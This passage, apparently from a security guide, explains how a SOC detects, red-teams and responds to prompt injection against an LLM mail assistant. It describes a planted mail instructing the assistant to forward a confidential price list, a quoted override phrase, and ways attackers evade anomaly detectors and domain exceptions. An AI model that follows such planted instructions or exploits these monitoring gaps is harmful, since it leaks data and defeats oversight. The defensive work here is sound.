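```

The wording of the mail doesn't affect this rule. But the rule also raises an alert whenever an employee replies to a supplier with details from a confidential contract, so its usefulness depends on how often that happens.

Elastic applies the same idea to AI tools on employees' computers. Its rule *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* flags a tool that encodes or splits up data and then connects to an address outside the local network. Attackers often encode stolen data before sending it out, but programs also routinely encode data and make outside connections for harmless reasons.

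Other rules count repeated events. *Part 3* of a Microsoft blog series on monitoring generative AI (singhabhi, 2025) proposes an alert when one IP address causes three or more injection warnings within ten minutes, although its sample query counts them over a whole day. It also proposes a rule that looks for five users who send the same prompt within an hour, which could mean that an attacker controls several accounts. This rule could also raise a false alarm when five employees click the same button, such as "Summarise my unread mail", if the product sends the same text each time.

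Counting suspicious events by user works best against direct injection. In an indirect attack, the users are honest, and an outsider who emails thirty employees may cause only one suspicious event in each session. The SOC then has to group events by shared sender or document. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for documents that repeatedly appear alongside safety violations or that rank high in search results for unrelated questions.

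### Departures from normal behaviour

A SOC can also record what normal use looks like and raise an alert when something differs from it enough. singhabhi gives the example of a user who normally makes ten requests a day and suddenly makes 500 in an hour. A rule for this might be:

```
baseline:  each user's average requests per day, last 30 days
alert if:  requests in the past hour > 10 x that average
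```

Similar rules can flag a user who signs in from Seattle and sends requests from Moscow ten minutes later, or an application that suddenly switches to a different model. Soto adds two more signals, unexpected routing to another model provider and abnormal chains of requests.

Rules that compare behaviour with a baseline can catch an attack that nobody has described before, but the unusual behaviour they flag is often harmless. For example, an accountant may use the assistant far more at the end of the quarter, and a new model version can change the length of answers and the number of refusals for everyone at once. If an attack was already under way while the SOC collected the baseline, that attack counts as normal behaviour.

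A baseline of the user's account activity also does little to detect indirect injection, because the employee is working from the usual place and making a routine request. For the office assistant, a baseline of which tools it calls for each kind of request would be more useful. If the assistant has never sent a message when asked to summarise unread mail, the first time it does so deserves attention.

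### Effects outside the model

The remaining type of rule looks at what the application does to other systems. This one would find the sample record:

```
watch:     send_mail calls
alert if:  the verdict is "deny"
           and nobody in the company has written to
           the recipient's domain in the last 90 days
```

Failed tool and API calls can also give early warning, as David C points out.

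A SOC can monitor employees' computers for AI programs that connect to new domains. Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* raises an alert when an AI program on macOS, such as Claude, Cursor or Ollama, connects to a domain it has not contacted before. To limit alerts, the rule ignores more than a hundred domains and groups of domains. Even so, Elastic rates the rule's noise as medium and expects false alarms when vendors change their servers or programmers try new tools. The exceptions also create gaps, because they include all of amazonaws.com and github.io, where an attacker can rent storage or publish a page.

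File access and account activity can also provide evidence of an attack. Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* flags AI tools that open stored passwords, login keys or browser data. singhabhi recommends matching suspicious prompts with failed sign-ins on the same account within an hour, since together they suggest an account takeover.

Rules that detect an attack's effects work however the attacker phrased the injection, and they are probably the best place to start for a product with access to files and mail. But Elastic's rules apply to programs on the company's own computers. If the office assistant runs in a vendor's cloud, the SOC depends on the application's records and the mail server's log.

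### A test of four rules and an anomaly detector

In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems*, Alshammari and Alsaleh (2026) combined several of these methods and measured the result. They set up a gateway in front of Phi-3 Mini Instruct, a small Microsoft model, and sent its telemetry to Elastic's SIEM. A keyword filter in the gateway caught the most obvious attacks. Four SIEM rules then checked for patterns within any 60-second window.

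| Rule | Raises an alert when | Attacks it added to the filter's |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword burst | A session contains more than three phrases such as "override system prompt" | 28 |
| Refusal deviation | The share of refused requests in a session is more than two standard deviations from normal | 41 |
| Token spike | A request has more than 1.5 times the recent median number of tokens | 7 |
| Provenance anomaly | A source linked to earlier attacks appears in more than two sessions | 5 |

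The last component was a one-class support vector machine, an anomaly detector that learns a boundary around normal behaviour and flags whatever falls outside it. Alshammari and Alsaleh trained it on 1,200 benign interactions with the gateway, so it needed no examples of attacks. Its inputs were seven numbers for each interaction: token count, the entropy (randomness) of the answer, whether the model refused, response time, keyword matches, another detector's score and a risk score. They set its threshold to flag at most 15% of benign data.

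The test used 900 malicious prompts and 200 benign ones from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The full system caught 729 of the malicious prompts, a recall of 0.810. It also flagged 22 benign prompts, so 729 of its 751 alerts were correct, a precision of 0.971. It took 2.3 seconds on average to raise an alert, compared with 4.1 seconds for the rules without the anomaly detector. (Whether an alert leads to action in time is a separate matter.)

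The anomaly detector found 162 attacks that the filter and the rules had missed. In 74% of these, the answer had unusually high entropy and took unusually long. Attackers can influence the entropy. Among 30 missed attacks that Alshammari and Alsaleh reviewed, some asked the model to use minimal punctuation, which reduced the entropy from a typical 4.8 bits to 2.1. A harmless answer can also take unusually long if the server is busy.

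The abstract also reports that the system reduced the attack success rate to 19.0%. Alshammari and Alsaleh define a successful attack as one that produces a harmful answer, but 19.0% is the share of attacks that the system missed (171 of 900). The success rates given for the keyword filter alone (46.0%) and the filter with the rules (37.0%) also equal the shares missed. These figures could be true success rates only if the model gave harmful answers to every missed prompt and to none of the detected ones. That is unlikely, especially as the telemetry does not change the model's answers, so the 19.0% is best read as a miss rate.

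#### Does the test contain injections?

The malicious prompts came from *CySecBench* (Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2025), a dataset built for a different purpose. It contains 12,662 requests for help with cyberattacks, in ten categories such as malware, network attacks and cloud attacks. A typical entry asks how to execute an SQL injection step by step. Such a request is harmful, but it does not try to override the developer's instructions. Wahréus and colleagues distinguish their collection from prompt injection datasets because they wanted plain requests on which researchers could test separate jailbreaking methods.

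Alshammari and Alsaleh divide their 900 prompts into five groups of 180: direct injection, indirect injection, text disguised by encoding, attempts to override system instructions, and role-based jailbreaks. None of these groups is a CySecBench category. Alshammari and Alsaleh may have rewritten the requests or placed them inside documents, but they don't describe doing so. Their example of a hard-to-detect attack is a request to explain how SQL injection works, which is again a question about hacking.

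The results are therefore weak evidence about prompt injection. They mainly show that the system could distinguish requests for help with cyberattacks from ordinary instructions, using signs such as refusals and odd answers. For example, an outsider's email asking the office assistant to forward a price list is not about hacking, and a model that follows it does not refuse. The session rules are even harder to assess because CySecBench consists of separate prompts, so the rules' results depend on how someone grouped those prompts into sessions. Alshammari and Alsaleh did not test attackers who adapt to the detector, and they caution that the results may not carry over to other models or kinds of work.

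### What happens when attacks are rare

Four out of five prompts in the test were malicious, but almost all prompts in a real company are harmless, so a larger share of alerts there will be false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that for this reason an intrusion detection system is limited more by its false alarm rate than by its ability to recognise attacks.

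Suppose a company has 100,000 prompts a day, of which one in 1,000 is malicious. With a recall of 81%, the system catches 81 of the 100 attacks. In the test it flagged 22 of 200 benign prompts, a false positive rate of 11%, so it also flags about 10,989 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Of roughly 11,070 alerts, 81 are real, or about one in 137. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate:

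precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Because the test had only 200 benign prompts, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 16%. Precision is about 1% or lower across that range. For half the alerts to be real attacks at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

The same calculation can compare the system's three stages. The number of false alarms in the middle row is calculated from the reported precision.

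| Detection | Caught, of 900 | Flagged in error, of 200 | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 486 | 6 | 54 | 2,997 | 1.8% |
| With the four rules | 567 | 14 | 63 | 6,993 | 0.9% |
| With the anomaly detector | 729 | 22 | 81 | 10,989 | 0.7% |

The crude keyword filter has the highest proportion of alerts that are real attacks. Adding the anomaly detector catches 18 more attacks a day but also raises about 4,000 more false alarms, or roughly 220 for each extra attack. The test's own precision figures don't show this increase, because they stay above 0.97 at every stage.

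Alshammari and Alsaleh warn that their mix of prompts does not represent real traffic, but they underestimate how many false alerts real traffic would produce. They calculate that a company with 10,000 queries a day would get about 110 false alerts a month and spend 27.5 hours reviewing them. At a false positive rate of 11%, 10,000 mostly harmless queries would produce about 1,100 false alerts every day. Reviewing these would take 275 hours a day at the paper's assumed 15 minutes per alert, which is the work of more than thirty analysts.

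Better detectors can also produce mostly false alarms when injections are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested one that ranked injections above harmless inputs almost perfectly. When one input in ten was an injection, its precision was 89.3%. At one in a thousand, its precision would be 7.0% with the same threshold.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of a detector that raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs are attacks. If only 0.1% of runs were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be true. The share of true alerts also depends on what the harmless runs are like. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alerts were true when the harmless runs were ordinary ones, but only 3.9% were when the harmless runs were all chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A company whose staff routinely send confidential files to outsiders should therefore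 expect more false alarms than one whose staff rarely do.

Agents read many texts for each task, so even a low false positive rate per text can produce false alarms in many tasks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports what detectors catch at a false positive rate of 1%, and counts the harmless tasks in which they flag at least one tool output. If an assistant reads thirty harmless emails per task and a detector has an independent 1% chance of flagging each one, about 26% of these tasks will contain a false alarm.

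#### Joining signals and watching only certain actions

A SOC can raise the share of alerts that are real, without a better detector, by requiring a second sign of an attack. Suppose it also requires an attempt to contact a new destination before raising an alert. If such an attempt occurs in 80% of the attacks the detector catches and in 1% of its false alarms, about 65 true and 110 false alerts remain each day, so more than a third of the alerts are real.

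That improvement depends on the two signals raising false alarms for different reasons. If employees' long, unusual tasks set off both, the second signal might appear in 10% of the false alarms, which would leave about 1,100. Alshammari and Alsaleh's system gives an event the highest priority when a rule and the anomaly detector both flag it, but the detector also uses the keyword matches behind one of the rules, so the two provide less independent confirmation than they seem to. A refused tool call and a failed sign-in should usually be a better pair because they come from different systems.

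The SOC can also limit alerts to actions that could do serious harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same calculation for defences against impersonation and notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate among the events checked. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 prompts lead the assistant to send something outside the company, and 50 of those are attacks. The base rate is then 2.5%, and the same detector gives about 41 true and 215 false alerts.

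| Alert condition | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags any prompt | 81 | 10,989 | 0.7% |
| Second signal in 10% of false alarms | 65 | 1,099 | 6% |
| Second signal in 1% of false alarms | 65 | 110 | 37% |
| Detector flags a prompt that leads to sending | 41 | 215 | 16% |

The figures for the second signal and for outgoing actions are assumptions, so a SOC would have to measure its own. Each approach also misses some attacks. A rule about outgoing actions can't detect a false summary, for example, and an attacker who uses a familiar destination avoids the second signal. The SOC can still keep the weaker warnings in the SIEM without raising alerts, so that an analyst who investigates a blocked email can see the warnings from the same session.

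Elastic (2026) takes a related approach on employees' computers. One of its rules applies only after the company's endpoint protection has raised an alert for another reason, such as a malicious file. If an AI coding or assistant tool triggered the alert, or started the program that did, the rule marks the alert as critical, which moves it up the queue.

### What SOC staff say about using LLMs

SOCs have so many alerts to review that they have a reason to use language models themselves. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. All 25 had used LLMs, and they included analysts, engineers, managers and members of red teams, who attack their own organisation to test its defences.

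The participants found LLMs most useful for repetitive work with text, such as writing incident reports and summarising daily news about attackers. During the study, one SOC moved a report-writing tool from testing to production. Others used models to understand unfamiliar systems. One red team member could not make sense of a log from a wireless network controller, so they gave a model the device's documentation and then the log.

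Most did not want a model to make the central security decisions. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one of them said. Models also lacked information about the company. A SOC manager described one that kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

A few SOCs had gone further. One large international company used an LLM to help automate its response to certain alerts, including alerts that one account had been used in two distant places within an implausibly short time.

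Participants rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks the researchers presented. The manager with the backup problem expected people to skip a check once because the tool had been right so far, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions nobody had agreed to let it make. A few participants admitted they did not always check a model's output, and blamed time pressure, fatigue and growing trust, among other things.

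A majority wanted LLMs to err on the side of false positives and leave the final judgement to people. This is understandable because a missed intrusion usually does far more harm than an unnecessary review. But when attacks are rare, a small increase in the false positive rate produces many more alerts, which adds to the time pressure and fatigue that lead people to stop checking. Favouring false positives makes more sense for a few high-risk actions than for every prompt.

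Many participants also did not use the safeguards they recommended. Nearly all mentioned retrieval as a way to give a model knowledge of the company, but only one reported using it. Almost all thought a company could easily prevent data leaks by hosting models itself, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOC.

The interviews record opinions rather than measured performance, and the participants were mostly from Western Europe and probably more interested in LLMs than their colleagues. Some of their complaints concern models from early 2025, which are now far out of date. Thurner and colleagues expect organisational problems, such as security products that do not exchange data, to outlast the limits of any particular model.

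### Protecting an analyst's LLM assistant

Outsiders can influence some of the text in security logs, so an LLM assistant that reads those logs for an analyst is exposed to indirect prompt injection. Thurner and colleagues did not include prompt injection in their list of risks, but participants repeatedly raised it themselves, and one asked for response plans for attacks on LLMs.

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, propose checks before and after the model. The first check runs in the SIEM, before any alert reaches the assistant. Ordinary pattern matching moves suspicious text into a separate field, cuts it to a maximum length and replaces known injection phrases with a neutral marker. The rest of the alert, such as the source address, stays available to the analyst.

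Next, the model checks whether the cleaned alert still contains an attempt to give it instructions. The prompt for this check includes an instruction not to block ordinary discussions of prompt injection, which are common in a SOC. After the assistant answers, another check requires the response to be correctly structured and to contain one of four permitted actions: block an address, delete a file, stop a process, or do nothing.

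When either of these model checks blocks text, the system writes a record that the SIEM turns into a high-priority alert. The analyst learns that somebody may be trying to manipulate the assistant and which address the attempt came from. If the system discarded the text without writing a record, the SOC would lose this evidence.

In a test with 20 injections, the pattern matching caught 3 and the model-based checks caught 18. Even if the 20 were a random sample of real attacks, the true detection rate of the model-based checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Gazani and colleagues do not give a false positive rate, which matters for a check that has to run on every alert.

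The list of permitted actions prevents the assistant from inventing a new kind of action, but it would still allow the assistant to delete the wrong file or block a customer's address. The model also performs the checks itself, so an injection that changes its behaviour may also compromise those checks. Ordinary code could enforce the list and the format more reliably.

Another approach is to train the assistant's model. In *SecureCAI*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) wrote five principles for security work and trained the model to follow them, using pairs of responses as SecAlign does. One principle requires the model to keep an analyst's instructions separate from the material under analysis. Another forbids it to follow instructions in that material to play down signs of a threat. When testers find an attack that works, the system uses it to draft new or revised principles, which must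 pass a test before they take effect.

Ali and colleagues report that this reduced successful attacks by 94.7%, to a rate of 4.3%, while the model remained 95.1% accurate on harmless security tasks. These results come from their own collection of six types of attack.

The tool limits that protect the office assistant are just as useful here. An assistant that can only summarise alerts may mislead an analyst, but it cannot delete a file or block a customer. The participants in the interview study mostly wanted this kind of help, with a person checking the output before anyone acts on it. To check a summary properly, the analyst needs to see the original log entry next to it.

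## Finding unmanaged LLM use and checking that controls work

Detection rules work only on applications that send records to the SIEM. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into a public chatbot, the SOC's rules won't detect it. To know whether the company uses LLMs securely, the SOC has to look for applications nobody has told it about, compare the known ones with their approved configuration, and test the controls.

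### How common unmanaged use is

Unmanaged use, which security teams often call shadow AI, occurs when staff or software use LLM services that the organisation has not approved or does not know about. Most figures on it come from companies that sell related products. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collects several of them. TechRadar reports two newer ones in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) and *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026). It tags these articles with PagerDuty and Ricoh, which probably commissioned the surveys behind these figures.

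| Sample | Who ran or paid for it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 31,000 people, 2024 | Microsoft and LinkedIn | 78% of those who use AI at work bring their own tools |
| 48,000 people, 2025 | University of Melbourne and KPMG | 44% of employees have used AI against company policy, and 61% have avoided revealing their use |
| Organisations that had suffered a breach, 2025 | IBM | One in five reported a breach involving shadow AI |
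| Nearly 10,000 developer environments | A seller of discovery software | 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed |
| Office workers, June 2026 | Probably PagerDuty | 66% admit secretly using banned AI tools |
| Workers, October 2026 | Probably Ricoh | Half use unapproved tools every month |

These percentages measure different things. Someone who brings their own tool to a company without an AI policy has not broken any rule, and people who hide their use from an employer may also hide it from a survey. A SOC cannot work out from these figures how much unmanaged use its own company has, but it would be unwise to assume there is none.

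### What each kind of record reveals

No single source of records covers every kind of use.

| Records | What they can reveal | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network: web proxy and name lookups | Visits to chatbots, connections to model providers | The program behind a connection, models that run on the laptop, laptops away from the office without a proxy client |
| Identity: sign-ins and granted permissions | Outside AI services connected to a company mailbox or drive | Personal accounts, pasted text, most model keys |
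| Browser: extensions and visited sites | AI extensions, chatbots on web pages | Other browsers, private phones, desktop programs |
| Endpoint: programs, processes and settings on a computer | Coding agents, desktop assistants, local models, MCP servers | Short-lived scripts, virtual machines, agents in a vendor's cloud |
| Billing: invoices, expense claims, cloud bills | Paid subscriptions, model keys charged to the company | Free accounts, personal payment cards |

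Connected accounts deserve particular attention because their traffic can bypass both the laptop and the office network. Suppose a salesperson signs up for an outside scheduling agent and gives it permission to read and send mail. The vendor's servers then connect directly to the company's mail service. The agent has much the same powers as the office assistant but none of the company's controls. The identity system records the permission, so the SOC can list every outside service that may send mail and revoke access for any that nobody approved.

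A model key, the password a program uses to call a provider, is easiest to find when the company pays for it, because the provider's administration page then lists the key and its usage. The company can detect a programmer's personal key only indirectly, for example through a connection to the provider or a setting on the programmer's computer.

Network tools can also miss applications they haven't been set up to recognise. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps compares traffic with a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications. Canale and Soulis point out that it cannot discover an application outside that catalogue.

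#### Home-made agents

A short script that an employee writes to call a model is especially hard to find, because it has no installer or product name. A software inventory lists only the Python interpreter that runs it. If the SOC searches for its behaviour instead, such as an interpreter that holds an encrypted connection to the internet and starts a command shell, it will also flag many ordinary scripts. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they have identical processes and connections but only one calls a model. A rule that doesn't check which remote service a program connects to must flag both twins or neither.

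Their program, Agent Detector, therefore identifies the service first. Once an hour, it lists a Windows laptop's open connections and the program behind each, then matches the remote addresses to a catalogue of LLM services. Some providers publish addresses reserved for their service. For the others, Agent Detector relies on the DNS cache, the computer's short-lived list of recently looked-up names. It also checks whether the program has started a shell, but it does not read prompts.

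Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on 12 imitation agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of which were behavioural twins. Two rules based only on behaviour found 9 and 10 of the agents, but each also flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most of five runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads.

Detection would be harder on real laptops than in the main test, where every scan took place within seconds of the agent starting and Canale and Soulis had corrected the detector after it failed on some of the same cases. In a separate test on an agent that worked intermittently, only 15 of 40 scans at random moments found it. Names also disappear from the DNS cache after one to five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open to a provider without reserved addresses. The detector missed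 a script that ran for five seconds, an agent inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unknown relay. Continuous records of name lookups and new processes should catch the short script, but the researchers did not test this.

#### Why one search is not enough

Agents can write scripts, install MCP servers and set up other agents, so the number of unapproved tools can grow between searches. Canale and Soulis describe this with a simple model. *X<sub>t</sub>* is the number of unapproved tools in month *t*, and *A<sub>t</sub>* is the number of employees with an unapproved agent, each of whom adds *ρ* tools a month. The company retires a share *δ* of the tools every month. A share *φ* of the tools are themselves agents, and each of those creates *σ* more:

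*X<sub>t+1</sub>* = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X<sub>t</sub>* + *ρA<sub>t</sub>*

The number levels off if *σφ* is smaller than *δ* and grows exponentially if *σφ* is larger. In their illustration *σφ* is 0.1, so retiring 5% of tools a month does not stop the growth, while retiring 15% stabilises the number at ten tools per employee. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*, so the model does not predict what will happen in any real company, but it shows why the rate at which a company finds and retires tools could matter more than the number it finds in one search.

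A company can retire a tool by banning it, replacing it with an approved one, or bringing it under management. Agent Detector shows the employee a notice about the company's policy and records that they accepted it, but does not block anything. This seems sensible for well-meaning staff, who may respond to a ban by moving their work to a private phone that none of the company's records cover. It would be too lenient for an unknown service with permission to send company mail. The SOC should disconnect such a service at once.

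### Checking the configuration

Once the SOC knows about an application, it needs an approved description to compare it with. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends a central inventory of models in production, along with documentation and review of every change to their code and configuration. For an LLM application, the inventory should also include whatever determines what the model can read and do. An entry for the office assistant might be:

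```
application:   mail-assistant
owner:         workplace IT
model:         provider, name and exact version
prompt:        system prompt, version 14
tools:         search_mail, search_documents, send_mail
permissions:   read the user's mail and shared documents;
               send to colleagues and established contacts
data sources:  user's mailbox, shared documents except HR
policies:      outbound-mail, version 7
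logs:          to the SIEM, at least hourly on working days
```

A scheduled program can read the actual settings and raise an alert if they differ from the entry and nobody has approved the change. For example, an administrator who gives the assistant access to the HR folder is not attacking it, but the next successful injection could then expose salaries. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, lists newly enabled plugins and changed permissions among the things to log. The inspect layer of the OWASP GenAI Security Project's Agent Control Standard is meant to keep such a list current.

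The check should cover logging too. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* explains that Azure AI Services, Azure OpenAI and Copilot Studio each have their own logging mechanism that the customer must configure. A team could easily set up one and assume it covers the others. An alert for missing records helps catch this. Agent Detector, for example, writes a summary after every scan, even if it finds nothing, so a laptop that stops sending summaries may have a broken or deleted detector.

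Inventories go out of date in less obvious ways. Many coding tools read their list of MCP servers from a file in the project folder, but Agent Detector checks only the files in the user's profile. It once reported traces of a GitHub Copilot tool that was not installed, because another Copilot product had begun using the same folder. A vendor can also change how a rented assistant behaves without changing any setting that customers can read.

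### A harmless attack on the mail assistant

A configuration check can confirm that version 7 of the outgoing-mail policy is active, but someone has to attempt to steal the price list to find out whether the policy would stop the theft. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to send attacks along the route a real attacker would use, with the production filters switched on and the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. Each attack should include an automatic check for whether it succeeded.

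For the office assistant, the tester writes a decoy price list with invented prices, labels it confidential and stores it among the company's documents. From an outside account, the tester then sends a test employee a routine-looking mail about an order. The mail includes an instruction to forward the price list to an address that the company secretly owns. The test employee asks the assistant to deal with whatever needs doing in the inbox. (A request for a summary would be too easy if the assistant uses a fixed plan.)

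The tester checks four results in order:

| Check | Evidence of success | Where to look after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the product refuse? | The decoy never reaches the outside address | Filter, model, rule on outgoing mail |
| Did a log appear? | The SIEM has a record with the decoy's identifier, the outside mail, the recipient and the verdict | Missing hook, renamed field, lost records |
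| Did an alert fire? | An alert identifies this session | Conditions and exceptions in the rule |
| Did someone act? | An analyst finds the mail and looks for other recipients | Overfull queue, unclear alert, gap between shifts |

The first check can pass because the filter removed the mail, the model ignored the instruction, or the code blocked the tool call. With a good model, the code will rarely have anything to block, so a faulty rule could go unnoticed for months. OWASP therefore also recommends sending crafted tool calls straight to the access controls, bypassing the model. The tester submits a `send_mail` call with the decoy attached and expects a refusal. This also produces the blocked call that the other three checks need.

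For the second check, the tester should measure how long the record takes to arrive and check whether the agent can alter or suppress it. Searching for the decoy's identifier is safer than searching for its words, because the model may have encoded them. *V5. Secure LLM Integration*, from an early OWASP draft, described the same problem with canary tokens, which are unique words that developers put in a prompt so that software can detect them if they leak into an answer. The draft added an entropy check to catch encoded text.

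The alert rule for blocked mail applies only to unfamiliar domains. If one test message gets through, its domain becomes familiar and later tests to it raise no alert, so each round needs a new domain. The SOC also should not exempt the test account from alerts.

Analysts should not know about the test in advance, since they would probably respond faster than usual. The SOC's manager should know, so that nobody blocks a real supplier or shuts down the assistant for the whole company. If the analyst opens the alert but does not know what to do, one remedy from OWASP's guidance on input threats is to attach suggested next steps to the alert.

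OWASP lets testers accept a successful attack if the alert and response would reduce the harm enough. That might be reasonable for a false note in the assistant's memory, which an analyst can delete before anyone relies on it, but not for the price list, because the mail leaves within seconds.

The company can leave a decoy in place after the test. OWASP treats access to a decoy with no legitimate use as a sign that agents are misbehaving. But an ordinary question about prices could retrieve this decoy, so a permanent one should be about something nobody has a reason to search for.

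### How many clean runs are enough

A model may ignore a planted instruction nineteen times and follow it on the twentieth. The security company NVISO argues in *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) that test methods built for deterministic software fail on AI for reasons like this. OWASP asks testers to run each attack several times and report how often it succeeds instead of a single pass or fail.

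Even a perfect series of runs leaves some doubt. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

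| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A developer who says that the assistant follows fewer than 1% of such instructions therefore needs about 300 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same statement needs about 475 runs. Canale and Soulis give a similar warning about their own result. Although Agent Detector found 12 of 12 agents, the 95% interval for its detection rate goes down to 74%. (Their interval is two-sided, which makes it slightly wider than the bound in the table.)

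A 1% failure rate may still be too high. An attacker who sends a hundred mails, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For the price list, the tester would probably do better to test the rule for outgoing mail. That rule is code and returns the same result for the same call, so the tester can try each kind of recipient and file once or twice instead of repeating one case hundreds of times.

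The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and this assumption is easy to violate. Canale and Soulis's detector found the intermittent agent in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights. The scans kept hitting nearly the same point in the agent's regular cycle, so five runs provided little more information than one. The extra rights did not cause the difference.

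A tester who sends 300 copies of one planted mail learns only how the assistant handles that mail. Testing 30 different wordings ten times each is more informative, but for predicting how the assistant will handle a new wording, the effective sample size may be closer to 30 than 300. If the developer changes the filter after a failure, the tester can reuse the mails that exposed the problem to check the fix, but needs new ones to estimate the failure rate. The tester should also restart the count after a change to the model, the system prompt or the tools.

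No SOC can test its analysts 300 times. If the analysts responded successfully in four exercises a year, the upper bound on their rate of failing to respond would still be 53%. The exercises are more useful for finding where an alert got stuck.

### Verification standards and questions for suppliers

A company can use OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* as its list of checks. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. A tester can verify each one, such as whether an agent's credentials change on a defined schedule. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI applications, level 2 is for production systems and those that process personal data, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems, which would include the office assistant.

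The requirements for agents that Beard summarises in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* include human approval for high-impact actions, permissions for individual tools, a list of approved MCP servers, a way to shut the agent down, and screening of tool results for injections before they reach the model. Beard argues that a policy or a supplier's assurance does not prove that controls work. The point is sound, although Beard's employer, LRQA, sells security testing.

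A product can still meet a requirement with a weak control. *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, a chapter from a partly Japanese translation of the standard made before version 1.0, requires signature-based alerts for known jailbreaks and injections. A short list of forbidden phrases might satisfy this.

The same chapter allows an application to log full prompts and answers only after a security-relevant event, or with the user's consent and a documented legal basis. This protects employees' privacy but would prevent analysts from searching last month's prompts for a newly discovered attack. RAND, by contrast, recommends tamper-evident logs of all inputs and outputs. A company could partly reconcile the two by storing a hash of every exchange but keeping the full text only when an exchange triggers a warning.

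RAND also recommends regular security assessments after deployment. For products that use outside models, it recommends quarterly audits for weaknesses inherited from those models. Its tables refer to an older edition of OWASP's top ten, so AISVS is the better starting point for agents.

If the company rents its assistant, it has to ask the supplier about much of this. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests five groups of questions:

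- What data does the supplier store, where, and for how long?
- Can customers opt out of data retention and training, and how does the supplier enforce that choice?
- How does the supplier review plugins and tools, and how quickly does it fix security problems?
- Can customers log prompts, retrieved sources and tool actions?
- How does the supplier report incidents, and what help does it provide?

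A general security certificate does not answer these questions. Jannawar writes in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* that SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common standards for auditing suppliers, do not cover prompt injection or leaks of the system prompt. (The "SOC" in SOC 2 does not refer to a security operations centre.) A certificate can still be useful evidence about ordinary matters like staff access and backups.

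The company should also ask whether it may plant its own test instructions, whether the supplier will announce changes to the model, and how the supplier measured resistance to injection. If the supplier reports no successful attacks in 100 independent attempts, that supports a success rate below about 3% for those attacks and that version of the model.

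## Responding to an attack and what past incidents show

Suppose an update had switched off the rule on outgoing mail, and the office assistant sent the price list to an outsider. Minutes later, an alert reaches the SOC. The analysts have to confirm that this was an attack, contain it, trace how far it went, clean up what it left behind and restore the service. They can do part of this through the company's mail server, identity system and network. For the rest, they need switches that the developer built into the assistant before the attack.

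| Step | What the SOC can do alone | What needs a switch from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Check the mail server's log, read the outsider's mail, ask the employee | Open the stored prompt, replay the session |
| Contain | Revoke the assistant's access tokens, block the recipient's domain, disable accounts | Turn off `send_mail` alone, make the assistant read-only, stop one session |
| Trace | Search the logs for the same sender, recipient or file | List every session that read a given mail, passage or memory note |
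| Clean up | Remove the mail from all mailboxes, replace exposed passwords and keys | Erase poisoned memory notes, index entries and saved summaries |
| Restore | Recover files from backup, unblock accounts | Turn tools back on one at a time, return memory to an earlier date |

### Confirming the attack

The mail server's log shows whether the price list left the company but not why, so the analyst also needs the employee's question and the text the model had read.

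A replay can help. The software gives the model the recorded prompt and tool results again and logs the tool calls it requests, but doesn't run them because that could send the price list a second time. The model may act differently when replayed. If an injection works one time in five, there is about an 11% chance that ten replays will all fail to reproduce it. A replay can therefore confirm an attack, but failed replays don't prove that a suspicious email is harmless. A replay also needs the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn if the model is rented.

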